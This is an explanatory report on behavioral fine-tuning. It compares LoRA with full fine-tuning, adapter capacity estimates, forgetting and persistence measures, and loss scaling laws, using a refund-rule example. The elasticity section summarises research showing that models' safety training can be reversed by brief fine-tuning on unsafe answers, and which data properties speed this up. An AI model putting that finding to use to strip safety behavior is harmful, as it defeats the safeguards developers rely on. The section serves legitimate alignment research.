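# Behavioral fine-tuning across model sizes and adaptation methods

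## What behavioral fine-tuning is and how it is measured

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Behavioral fine-tuning trains such a model further so that it follows a rule, habit or procedure it did not follow before. For example, a company may want its customer-support assistant to ask for an order number before discussing a refund. It could put that instruction in the prompt of every conversation, or it could train the model on conversations in which an assistant does this and leave the instruction out of the prompt. Only the second approach is fine-tuning, because it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions.

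The term "behavioral fine-tuning" is fairly new, and people use it loosely. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to distinguish training from prompting. The experimenters train the model on decision tasks until it consistently picks a certain kind of action, and never tell it in a prompt who it is supposed to be. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) uses a simpler method, training on 1,000 question-and-response pairs per behavior, all written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. One of the behaviors is a preference for owls. Each example has an empty system message (the slot where a developer normally puts standing instructions), so nothing in the prompt asks for owls and the preference has to come from the model's weights. Much of the relevant work does similar training under older names such as instruction tuning.

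### Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and on-policy training

In pretraining, a developer trains a model on a very large body of text to predict each token from the tokens before it. The pretrained model continues text and does little else reliably. For example, if given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Fine-tuning is any later training on a smaller, chosen dataset.

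The commonest kind is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given example responses. For a prompt x and an example response y, it adjusts the weights θ to make this loss as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The inner sum runs over the tokens of the response, and each term grows as the model gives less probability to the token in the example. In the support case, x is a customer's message about a pair of shoes and y is a reply that asks for the order number. Pretraining uses the same loss on all of its text. In SFT, the loss usually excludes the prompt, as Lambert explains, so the model learns to write replies rather than customer messages. In a longer conversation, the developer also decides whether the loss includes every assistant turn or only the last. This choice matters for a rule about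 what comes first. If the loss includes only the last turn, the turn that asks for the order number may contribute nothing, unless the developer also splits the conversation into separate examples.

SFT is off-policy, meaning the example responses come from another source, such as a human writer or a stronger model. In on-policy training, usually reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses itself, a person or a program grades them, and the training makes well-graded responses more likely. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares off-policy training to watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions a beginner rarely reaches. Reinforcement learning is more like playing one's own games and finding out only who won. Strictly, on-policy responses must come from the current version of the model, but Lambert notes that many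 researchers also accept responses from an earlier checkpoint of the same model. Many on-policy methods add a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from where it began.

### Rules, facts and skills

Suppose the company also wants to teach its assistant that returns close after 30 days, and how to calculate a partial refund when one discount covered two items. The return window is a fact and the calculation is a skill. The order-number rule requires no new fact or skill, since any current chat model can already ask for an order number, so training only has to change when the assistant asks for it.

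Training data for a behavior also differ from training data for a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a dataset with 24 examples for each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact in some scenario. Examples of the order-number rule would share almost no content except the question that comes first. One customer might have the wrong shoes, another a broken lamp, and another a double charge.

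Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) argue in *From Style to Facts* that there is no firm distinction between teaching a model a style and teaching it facts. They connect the two through a series of small steps: writing in British English, writing as a British person would, playing an athlete on England's World Cup team, and behaving as though England had won the 2025 tournament. A model that has learned the last of these has in effect learned a (false) fact. They propose looking at how much information the training must convey, what kind it is, what format the examples have, and how closely the test resembles the training. They estimate that a tone of voice takes about 5 bits, enough to pick one option out of 32, whereas a collection of encyclopedia articles contains hundreds of separate facts.

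The argument seems right about the middle of the range, where much of what people call behavior lies. The retail policy in *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, has a rule similar to the order-number rule. The agent must first identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already given a user ID. *trajectory-judge* (2026) gives its refund agent eight rules, including looking up the order before judging it, refunding exactly the authorised amount, and escalating when the customer is not eligible. An eight-rule procedure contains far more information than one habit, so a method that teaches the habit efficiently may not teach the procedure.

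### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. A matrix W takes in a list of numbers x and produces another list, Wx. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. This takes a lot of memory because the training software stores several extra numbers for each weight it updates. Full fine-tuning also produces a complete copy of the model for each new behavior.

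Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It replaces a matrix W with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

W stays frozen, and training changes only the two thin matrices B and A. If W has d<sub>out</sub> rows and d<sub>in</sub> columns, then A has r rows and d<sub>in</sub> columns, B has d<sub>out</sub> rows and r columns, and their product BA has the same shape as W. At the start, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, so their product is zero and the model is initially unchanged. Each training step then adjusts A and B to reduce the loss. Afterwards, the developer can add the scaled product to W, which gives an ordinary model that runs at the ordinary speed, or store the pair separately as an "adapter" and swap it for another when the task changes.

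A reduces the input to r numbers, where r is the rank, and B expands those numbers into a correction to the output. At rank 1, the correction always lies along a single direction, and only its size and sign vary with the input. At rank 16, the correction can combine 16 directions. A low-rank correction might be enough for a rule like "ask for the order number first". *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) claims that it is not enough for multi-step procedures.

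Alpha scales the correction without adding capacity. The product BA is multiplied by alpha/r, so with the common setting of alpha 32 and rank 16, the model adds twice BA. Dividing by r keeps the size of the early updates from changing with rank. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains that BA is a sum of r single-direction pieces, so (1/r)BA is their average, and the expected value of that average after the first step does not depend on r. Hu and colleagues observe that with Adam, the usual training algorithm, tuning alpha is roughly equivalent to tuning the learning rate, the step size of each update. LoRA and full fine-tuning suit different learning rates, so a fair comparison has to tune each separately.

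The saving is easy to work out for one matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns:

| Method | Calculation | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | (16 × 4,096) + (4,096 × 16) | 131,072 |

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 16 trains 0.78% as many numbers as full fine-tuning. The count rises in proportion to the rank, so at rank 2,048 the adapter is as large as the matrix. At rank 4,096 it is twice as large, and BA can equal any change that full fine-tuning could make. As *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* points out, some rank is therefore always enough, and the dispute is about ranks low enough to train fewer numbers than full fine-tuning.

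The share of a model's parameters that LoRA trains depends on which matrices get an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and could train as little as 0.01% of GPT-3's parameters. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) put rank-64 adapters on all the linear layers of much smaller models and trained between 3.1% and 12.6% of the parameters. Because both setups are LoRA, a claim that "LoRA" did or did not match full fine-tuning means little without the rank and the list of adapted layers.

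### Learning, spread, forgetting and persistence

Once the company has trained its assistant, it can measure how well the assistant learned the rule. It writes new refund requests similar to those in the training data and counts how often the assistant asks for the order number before discussing the refund.

It can also measure how far the rule spreads beyond prompts of that kind. The company would probably want the rule to hold when a customer asks for an exchange instead of a refund, writes in Spanish, or insists that a colleague has already checked the number. Spread also includes cases the company would not want, such as the assistant demanding an order number from someone who only wants the opening hours.

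Forgetting is a drop in the model's earlier abilities caused by fine-tuning, and retention is how much of those abilities remains. To measure either, the company needs to run the same tests before and after training. These tests should cover skills unrelated to refunds, such as arithmetic or summarizing long emails.

Persistence is how well the new behavior survives later training on other data. For example, the company might train the assistant on a new product catalogue that contains no refund conversations. The behavior has persisted if the assistant still asks for the number afterward.

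Forgetting and persistence are easy to confuse because in both cases new training damages something older. Researchers studying forgetting measure how learning a new rule affects older abilities, while those studying persistence measure how well the rule itself survives later training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) separate the two using three training stages: pretraining on general text, post-training on a target dataset, and fine-tuning on something else. After the last stage, they compute three losses on held-out text. Loss on the final dataset measures the new learning, loss on the target dataset measures what persisted, and loss on general text measures how much of the model's broader ability remains.

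Research on continual learning, in which a model learns several tasks in succession, has its own standard scores. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of the field, writes a<sub>k,i</sub> for performance on task i after training on task k, and defines the forgetting rate over T tasks as

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\max_{i \le k \le T-1}\left(a_{k,i} - a_{T,i}\right)$$

The forgetting rate is the average drop from best score to final score across the earlier tasks. In an invented example, the assistant learns the order-number rule, then a returns form, then a friendlier tone. It obeys the rule 95% of the time after the first round of training, 97% after the second and 70% after the third, a drop of 27 points from its best. Its score on the form falls from 80% to 75%, a drop of 5 points, so the forgetting rate is 16 points. If the tone scores 90%, the average final performance is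 78%, which looks respectable despite the large drop on the rule.

*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) objects that scores of this type combine two effects. Later training can erode an earlier ability or improve it, and researchers call the improvement backward transfer. A before-and-after comparison shows only the net effect, so a score can stay the same even when losses have occurred, if gains elsewhere offset them.

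### Why validation loss and behavior can disagree

Many studies report validation loss instead of evaluating the text the model generates. Validation loss is the SFT loss on example responses held out from training, meaning the average negative log-probability the model gives to their tokens. A lower loss is better. The measure takes little compute, needs no grader, and changes smoothly. Feng and colleagues choose it partly because their models are so small that task scores would be noisy and close to chance.

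The trouble for behavioral rules is that the loss averages over all the tokens, while a rule may hang on one of them. Take a reply of 40 tokens in which a single token decides whether the assistant asks for the order number or starts explaining the refund. Suppose the model gives probability 0.9 to each of the 39 routine tokens and 0.2 to the deciding one. Its average loss is 0.143, and it follows the rule about a fifth of the time. Now compare two ways in which training could improve it:

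| | Routine tokens | Deciding token | Average loss | Follows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.143 | about 20% |
| Training fixes the rule | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.105 | about 90% |
| Training polishes the wording | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.101 | about 20% |

The model with the better wording has the lowest loss but still breaks the rule four times in five. These figures are made up, and real training would normally improve predictions of both kinds of token together, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee that.

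A related problem comes from how the loss is computed. In training, the model predicts each token from the example's own earlier tokens, regardless of what it would have written itself, a practice called teacher forcing. Once the example reaches "could you give me your order", the word "number" is easy to predict. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how such easy later tokens can hide a failure on the early token that mattered, and can even weaken the training signal for it. In use, the model continues from its own earlier tokens instead. If the assistant skips the question in its first reply, it has to continue a conversation about a refund without an order number, a situation its training data never contained. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) discusses this mismatch, usually called exposure bias, and argues that a model trained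 this way does not learn to recover from its own mistakes.

A model may also have a rather poor loss even though it asks for the order number every time, because its wording differs from that of the examples. Losses are also hard to compare between datasets. O'Neill and colleagues use four datasets that differ about twentyfold in the number of response tokens per example, so across datasets they compare the improvement over the original model instead of the loss itself. They also have a separate judge score the finished outputs, to check whether ranking models by loss gives the right order. *EvoLM* (2025) makes a similar check by comparing perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) with accuracy on tasks.

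Even when behavior is observed directly, someone has to decide what counts as following the rule, and a grader can easily check the wrong thing. Suppose an assistant must ask for the order number before issuing a refund. If it refunds the right amount to the right customer without asking, it has broken the rule, but a grader who sees only the outcome will pass it. *trajectory-judge* addresses this problem. To check a rule about the sequence of steps, the grader has to read the whole conversation.

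### Four questions about size and method

There are several separate questions about whether behavioral fine-tuning works differently for large and small models, or for LoRA and full fine-tuning, and they may have different answers.

One question is whether a larger model needs fewer or more training examples before it reliably asks for the order number. Answering it requires defining "reliably" and specifying what counts as an example, since training on 1,000 different conversations differs from training on 100 conversations ten times each.

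Another question is whether LoRA teaches a model the rule as well as full fine-tuning does, given the same examples and a suitable learning rate for each. "As well" might mean reaching an equally low loss, following the rule as reliably on familiar requests, or following it as reliably when an angry customer writes in Spanish.

Another question is how much the model forgets during fine-tuning, and how this varies with model size and method. Comparisons are only fair between models that have learned the rule equally well, because a method that barely changes the model will cause very little forgetting but won't teach the company's assistant to ask for the order number.

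The remaining question is whether the size of the model, or the method used to teach the rule, affects how long the rule lasts under later training. Testing the model right after fine-tuning cannot answer this, even if the model scores well.

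## What theory predicts about adapter size, model size and resistance to change

Theory addresses two of these questions. An argument from information theory gives an estimate of how large an adapter must be to hold what fine-tuning teaches, and a theorem about data compression concerns how easily later training undoes that learning.

### How many bits an adapter has to hold

According to the capacity argument in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA should be able to match full fine-tuning if the adapter can store more information than the training data contains.

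In supervised training, every token of an example response gives the model information, so the total grows with the number of tokens. Reinforcement learning usually gives the model one score per episode, meaning one attempt at a task. Because the model generated the tokens itself, only the score provides new information about what the grader rewards. A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit.

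The argument can be made more exact for policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. The update from one episode is a product, G = S × A. S is the direction in weight space that makes the episode more likely, and A (the "advantage") is how much better the score was than expected. Given the training history, S does not depend on the reward function R, so all the information about R comes through A:

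$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A) \le \log_2 B$$

Here I is the information that the update carries about the reward function, H is entropy, and B is the number of distinct values A can take. If A can take two values, the limit is one bit. The formula does not include model size. If the model fails every time, A never varies, so its entropy is zero and the model learns nothing.

Thinking Machines applied this argument to its own training of Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 math problems, with 32 attempts at each. Those 320,000 episodes provide at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter on all of the model's weight matrices has about 3 million parameters. Earlier work on synthetic facts found that networks store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits, nearly 19 times the maximum from training.

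For supervised training, the sum also requires an estimate of the information in each token. Thinking Machines uses about one bit, a typical loss for a language model on new text. Suppose the company has 500 demonstrations of the order-number rule, each with 100 tokens of assistant replies:

- 500 demonstrations × 100 tokens × 1 bit = 50,000 bits
- 50,000 bits ÷ 2 bits per parameter = 25,000 parameters

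The rank-1 adapter has 120 times that many parameters. If the replies were ten times as long, the adapter would still have 12 times as many as it needed. Even 50,000 bits is too high an estimate, because that is how many it would take to memorize every reply word for word. The rule itself probably takes closer to the 5 bits that Zhao and colleagues estimated for a tone of voice.

### Measurements of adapter capacity

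The figure of 2 bits per parameter came from whole networks, and adapters might store less. To measure this, Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters to memorize random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits per sequence. On a tiny model of 2.2 million parameters, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter, a rank-16 adapter 3.40 and a rank-1 adapter 2.39. Rank-1 adapters on two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, stored between 2.0 and 2.5 bits per parameter, and the amount was still rising when training stopped.

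So 2 bits per parameter is a reasonable figure, except for attention-only adapters. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, an adapter on the MLP layers (which process each token separately) stored 2.27 bits per parameter, while a similarly sized adapter on the attention layers stored 0.53. Assuming 2 bits per parameter therefore overstates the capacity of an attention-only adapter, perhaps by a factor of four. Tan and colleagues note that attention adapters were sensitive to the learning rate, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

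A large supervised dataset can exceed an adapter's capacity. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, fine-tuned a model to write clinical notes. At 30,000 examples, ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning, while rank 8 and above kept up. Each example had about 1,000 output tokens, so at one bit per token the dataset held about 30 million bits. On a model like Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-4 adapter would hold about 24 million bits and a rank-8 adapter about 48 million. These estimates are too rough to predict the exact rank, but the match suggests that the argument gets the scale right.

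### Why having room is not enough

An adapter with enough capacity for a behavior may still fail to learn it. Thinking Machines acknowledges that sufficient capacity guarantees nothing about how many examples or how much compute training will need.

In *How LoRA Remembers?*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on Qwen3-8B to reproduce long texts exactly. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, a rank-64 adapter got 40.2% of the tokens right, and quadrupling the rank raised this only to 47.7%. When they concentrated training on tokens to which the model still gave a probability below 0.5, the rank-64 adapter got 91.1% right. It had enough capacity, but ordinary training had failed to use it. Reciting a text is a different task from following a rule, but ordinary training could fail in the same way on a rule that depends on one token.

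Reinforcement learning is also limited because it can only reward responses that the model already produces at least occasionally. Tan and colleagues planted random two-digit codes in the training data for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and trained the same rank-4 adapter in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the codes. GRPO, a common policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same prompt, stored none. Even when a code appeared 64 times in the training set, at most 10 of the 1,536 answers sampled from the model matched it. Similarly, reinforcement learning has plenty to reward if an assistant already asks for the order number a fifth of the time, but nothing to reward if it never asks, whatever the adapter's rank.

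When the model can already do most of what the training rewards, the necessary change may be tiny. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes an adapter that combines fixed random matrices using a handful of trained numbers. With 13 trained numbers, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on grade-school math problems, while supervised fine-tuning reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning did worse because nothing in a demonstration shows which of its features matter, so the model has to learn the wording along with the method.

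Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits. Training made three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, for a total of 90,000 episodes, so at one bit per episode it could have conveyed up to 90,000 bits. One bit per episode is therefore an upper limit, and the amount a model needs to store can be hundreds of times smaller. Morris and colleagues caution that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would make the change easier than usual.

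### A student test of reward density

If capacity limits LoRA, a reward that conveys more information should eventually require a higher rank. Gernitis tested this in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 report for a Stanford course, by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on math problems with three rewards. One scored only the final answer, another scored every reasoning step, and the densest scored every token by comparing it with a larger model's predictions. For each reward, Gernitis trained the model with LoRA at five ranks and with full fine-tuning, with three runs of each. The untrained model solved 37.5% of the test problems.

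| Reward given for | Rank 1 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 55.0% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Each reasoning step (best score during training) | 46.7% | 51.0% | 48.3% |
| Each token | 42.7% | 43.0% | 42.0% |

Rank made no clear difference under any reward. The test set had only 100 problems, so differences of about 5 points could be noise. At every rank, the model rewarded for reasoning steps learned to write more and more of them until it stopped giving answers and its score fell to zero.

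The experiment was probably too short to fill even the smallest adapter, so Gernitis's conclusion that the result falsifies the capacity hypothesis seems too strong. Each run had 100 steps of 16 answers, and no answer could exceed 1,536 tokens, so the densest reward covered at most 2.5 million tokens. A rank-1 adapter on a model of this size has roughly a million parameters and can hold about 2 million bits. Even at one bit per token, the reward supplied barely more information than that adapter could store. The capacity hypothesis would therefore also have predicted little or no difference here.

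### The elasticity theorem

Capacity concerns what a model can learn from fine-tuning. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines how easily that learning can be undone. Alignment here means training a pretrained model to behave as its developers intend, for example by refusing harmful requests. Ji and colleagues argue that models are "elastic", meaning that further training tends to return them to their pretrained behavior and takes far less data than the alignment did. The version published at the ACL conference in July 2025 won a Best Paper award.

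Their theory treats a language model as a compression program. A model that gives a text probability P can encode it in about −log₂ P bits, so training a model to predict a dataset is the same as training it to compress that dataset. They then make several simplifying assumptions:

- Every token is a 0 or a 1, so the responses in a dataset form a branching "token tree". The weight of each node is the share of responses that pass through it.
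- A model learns the top layers of the tree perfectly and nothing below them. Larger models learn to a greater depth.
- The probabilities at the bottom of the learned part follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and many are rare. The distribution has the same parameters for every dataset, and the datasets are independent.
- A model trained on several datasets learns the average of their trees, weighted by the size of each dataset.

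Let D<sub>1</sub> be the pretraining data, D<sub>2</sub> the alignment data, and D<sub>3</sub> a small dataset used later. Write k for the size of D<sub>1</sub> divided by that of D<sub>2</sub>, which is very large, and l for the size of D<sub>3</sub> divided by that of D<sub>2</sub>, which is very small. If γ<sub>1</sub> and γ<sub>2</sub> are normalized measures of how well the model compresses D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub>, the theorem states that

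$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

with both derivatives positive. The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the later dataset grows, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. In the refund example, the 500 demonstrations contain 50,000 tokens. If pretraining used 3 trillion, k is 60 million.

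Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, so the softer spring stretches more, and stiffness × stretch is the same for both. A dataset's size corresponds to stiffness, and the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset corresponds to stretch. Pretraining is an extremely stiff spring, and the order-number rule is a very soft one.

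### Problems with the theorem

The inverse proportion holds up on checking, but the direction of the change does not. In the proof, γ<sub>i</sub> is the expected value of X<sub>i</sub> log X. Here X<sub>i</sub> is the relative probability of a response in dataset i, and X is the weighted average (kX<sub>1</sub> + X<sub>2</sub> + lX<sub>3</sub>)/(k + 1 + l). Because the three variables are independent and have the same mean, differentiating at l = 0 gives

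$$k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl} + \frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = 0$$

The two derivatives therefore have opposite signs, but in the theorem both are positive. The published proof omits a term as large as the one it keeps. When k is large, γ<sub>2</sub> is the one that rises. Ji and colleagues interpret a rise as worse compression, but they define γ<sub>i</sub> as a constant minus the compressed length, so a rise means better compression. On these assumptions, a little unrelated data would slightly improve the model's fit to the alignment data.

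The assumption about averaging is also doubtful, because it describes a model trained on all three datasets together. In practice, a developer fine-tunes on the new data alone, with no term in the loss for the older datasets. Support for the claim that alignment degrades first therefore has to come from the experiments.

### Experiments on resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues use "resistance" for a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behavior. To test it, they fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B and saved three successive checkpoints of each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on responses from later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on responses from earlier ones (backward). They did this with three datasets, covering general instructions, truthfulness and safety.

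The backward direction had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were large, such as 0.227 against 0.323 for Llama3-8B on general instructions, and others were negligible, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 for Llama2-7B on truthfulness. However, the two directions use different target texts. If earlier checkpoints produce more predictable responses, the backward loss would be lower even without any pull toward pretraining.

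"Rebound" is the claim that a more thoroughly aligned model reverts faster when trained against its alignment. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behavior, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. They tested two pairs of behaviors: positive and negative film reviews, and safe and unsafe answers. Models with more of the desired training showed the desired behavior more strongly at first, lost it faster after a small amount of opposite training, and ended with less of it. The decline slowed with more opposite training, which they interpret as the model nearing its pretrained behavior.

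They report that rebound grows with both model size and the amount of pretraining data. Among Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones had a faster initial drop and a slower decline afterward. The same happened with checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, as its pretraining data increased from 2 to 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. Both trends also appeared in tests on film reviews with DPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The trend with model size held when the negative reviews came first. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the effect too, but one model of that size is not enough to show that the trend continues.

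The result on model size has a simpler explanation. If larger models learn more from each example, they will also learn the opposite behavior faster, whether or not anything pulls them back toward pretraining. Reversing the order of the two behaviors does not rule this out, because larger models would learn faster in either order. A better test would use data unrelated to the behavior in the later round of training.

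### Replies since 2025

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the elasticity framework to individual examples. It proposes that the examples furthest from an aligned model's own predictions do the most to restore pretrained behavior.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reproduced the rebound in newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They also found it in the other direction, with models trained to give harmful answers quickly returning to normal after a little benign training. In their experiments, the rebound was rapid regardless of how long the original training had lasted, which fits poorly with the claim that deeper alignment reverses faster.

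They explain rebound by the narrowness of the model's responses instead of the size of the datasets. In the simplest case, with one token and no interaction between different tokens, the force on a behavior is

$$F = -p\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-p)\sum_j b_j^2$$

where p is the probability that the model follows the rule, a<sub>i</sub> are the probabilities of the different ways of following it, and b<sub>j</sub> those of the different ways of breaking it. A negative F pushes the model away from the rule. Suppose the assistant follows the rule 90% of the time and has ten equally likely ways of breaking it. If it always asks for the order number in the same way, F is −0.89. If it has ten equally likely ways of asking, F is −0.08.

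To test this, Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safe responses, ranging from one fixed template to many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safe behavior faster, even when compared at the same level of safety. This also happened when the later data were ordinary instructions unrelated to safety, so faster learning of an opposite behavior cannot be the whole explanation. The results are consistent with the theory's predictions, but the experiments do not measure the forces directly.

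The return to pretrained behavior was also incomplete. Huang and colleagues took Gemma-2-2B models whose safety scores had fallen back to the starting level and measured the average log-probability they gave to the original safety data. In one set of runs, the average was −1.376 for the model before safety training, −1.152 for a model reversed after 128 steps of safety training, and −1.041 for one reversed after 1,024 steps. Models with more safety training also relearned the behavior faster. A simple pull back toward pretraining would not explain either result.

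### Predictions for small and large models

By the capacity argument, model size matters little for a rule taught with a few hundred demonstrations. The adapter does get larger with the model, because the matrices are larger and there are usually more of them. The table uses the same assumptions as before, 2 bits per parameter and 100 bits per demonstration:

| Model | Rank-1 parameters | Capacity in bits | Demonstrations needed to fill it |
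|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 550,000 | 1.1 million | 11,000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.15 million | 2.3 million | 23,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 million | 6 million | 60,000 |

LoRA should therefore have enough capacity for the order-number rule at any of these sizes. If low rank does cause problems, they should appear first in small models trained on large datasets. We cannot predict from this argument how many demonstrations a model needs before it follows the rule.

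Morris and colleagues add that larger models seem to need smaller updates. Averaged over six math tests, training 13 parameters gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about 66% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, while training 16 gave the 3-billion-parameter version about 29%. It is an open question whether this also holds for behavioral rules.

If Ji and colleagues are right about elasticity, an 8-billion-parameter assistant will stop asking for the order number sooner than a small one when later training contradicts the rule. This prediction about model size comes from their experiments, because in their theorem size affects only the depth of the tree, and depth does not appear in the result. The theorem does imply that more pretraining data makes a fine-tuned rule relatively weaker, and developers often train larger models on more data. The theorem does not distinguish LoRA from full fine-tuning.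 According to Huang and colleagues, the variety of the demonstrations matters more than the size of the model, so a company could make the rule last longer by writing the question in many different ways.

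## Loss measurements across model size, data volume and method

Researchers who vary model size, data and training method usually measure the result as validation loss, in nats per token. A nat is the unit given by natural logarithms, as a bit is by logarithms to base 2, and equals about 1.44 bits. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token. Lowering the loss by 0.01 nats raises the probability of a typical correct token by about 1% in relative terms, for example from 90% to 90.9%.

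### Scaling laws from 2021 to 2024

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) published an early scaling law for fine-tuning in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They pretrained models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and calculated how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without pretraining. That amount grew with model size N and fine-tuning data D roughly as N<sup>0.38</sup>D<sup>0.18</sup>, so a model ten times larger increased it about as much as a hundred times more Python did.

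Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fine-tuned models of 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarization. They fitted the results with the law

$$L(X, D) = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha} D^{\beta}} + E$$

where L is perplexity on test data, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and X is one other factor, such as model size or LoRA rank. E is a floor that no increase in X or D can get below. The exponents α and β set how quickly perplexity approaches the floor. From their fitted exponents, doubling each factor would shrink the distance to the floor by these amounts:

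| Doubled factor | LoRA, English–German translation | Full fine-tuning, English–German translation | LoRA, summarization | Full fine-tuning, summarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 22% | 30% | 7% | 15% |
| Pretraining data | 12% | 14% | 5% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning examples | 5% | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| LoRA rank | about 0% | – | about 0% | – |

Model size had the largest effect on loss, and LoRA rank had almost none. Full fine-tuning also seems to gain more than LoRA from extra examples, but that comparison is unreliable because Zhang and colleagues gave LoRA at most 100,000 examples and full fine-tuning at least 100,000. They also used rank 4 by default and tuned the learning rates only on the 1-billion-parameter model.

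The stretch of the curve matters because it has a bend in it. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, trained 30 models on datasets of 200 to 1.6 million examples. Loss fell slowly at first and settled into a power law only later. They fitted it with

$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E$$

where D<sub>l</sub> stands for what pretraining has already taught the model about the task. While D<sup>β</sup> is small next to D<sub>l</sub>, new examples barely change the loss. A set of 500 refund conversations could easily fall in this slow stretch, where an exponent from a large translation dataset would be a poor guide.

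### Nine models and four customer datasets

O'Neill and colleagues ran a much more controlled comparison. They trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and three Llama models, from 1 to 8 billion. They trained each model for one pass on 5,000 examples from one of four tasks: security, leasing, customer support and documentation. The researchers all work for Baseten, which sells model hosting and training, and the tasks come from its customers.

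They planned 1,008 runs. For LoRA, they tried five learning rates and four batch sizes (the number of examples per weight update) with every model and dataset. For full fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates and two batch sizes. They kept the 970 runs that ended with a lower loss than the original model. The other 38 were all LoRA runs at the highest learning rate.

Across nine models, four datasets and two shared batch sizes, full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss than LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons. LoRA achieved a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the original model. At the recommended settings, the average gap shrank from 0.008 nats in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.003 in the 32-billion one, so LoRA gave a typical token 0.8% less probability than full fine-tuning did in the smallest model and 0.3% less in the largest.

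Limited capacity probably does not explain the gap. The largest dataset, documentation, has about 15 million response tokens, or roughly 15 million bits by the estimate Thinking Machines uses. The rank-64 adapter on the smallest model has about 75 million parameters, enough to store around 150 million bits.

It is unclear whether the gap keeps shrinking in still larger models. O'Neill and colleagues also tried two larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The two methods came within 0.003 nats of each other at 80 billion parameters and differed by 0.002 to 0.016 nats at 235 billion. These were single runs with settings carried over from smaller models, so they provide little evidence about the trend.

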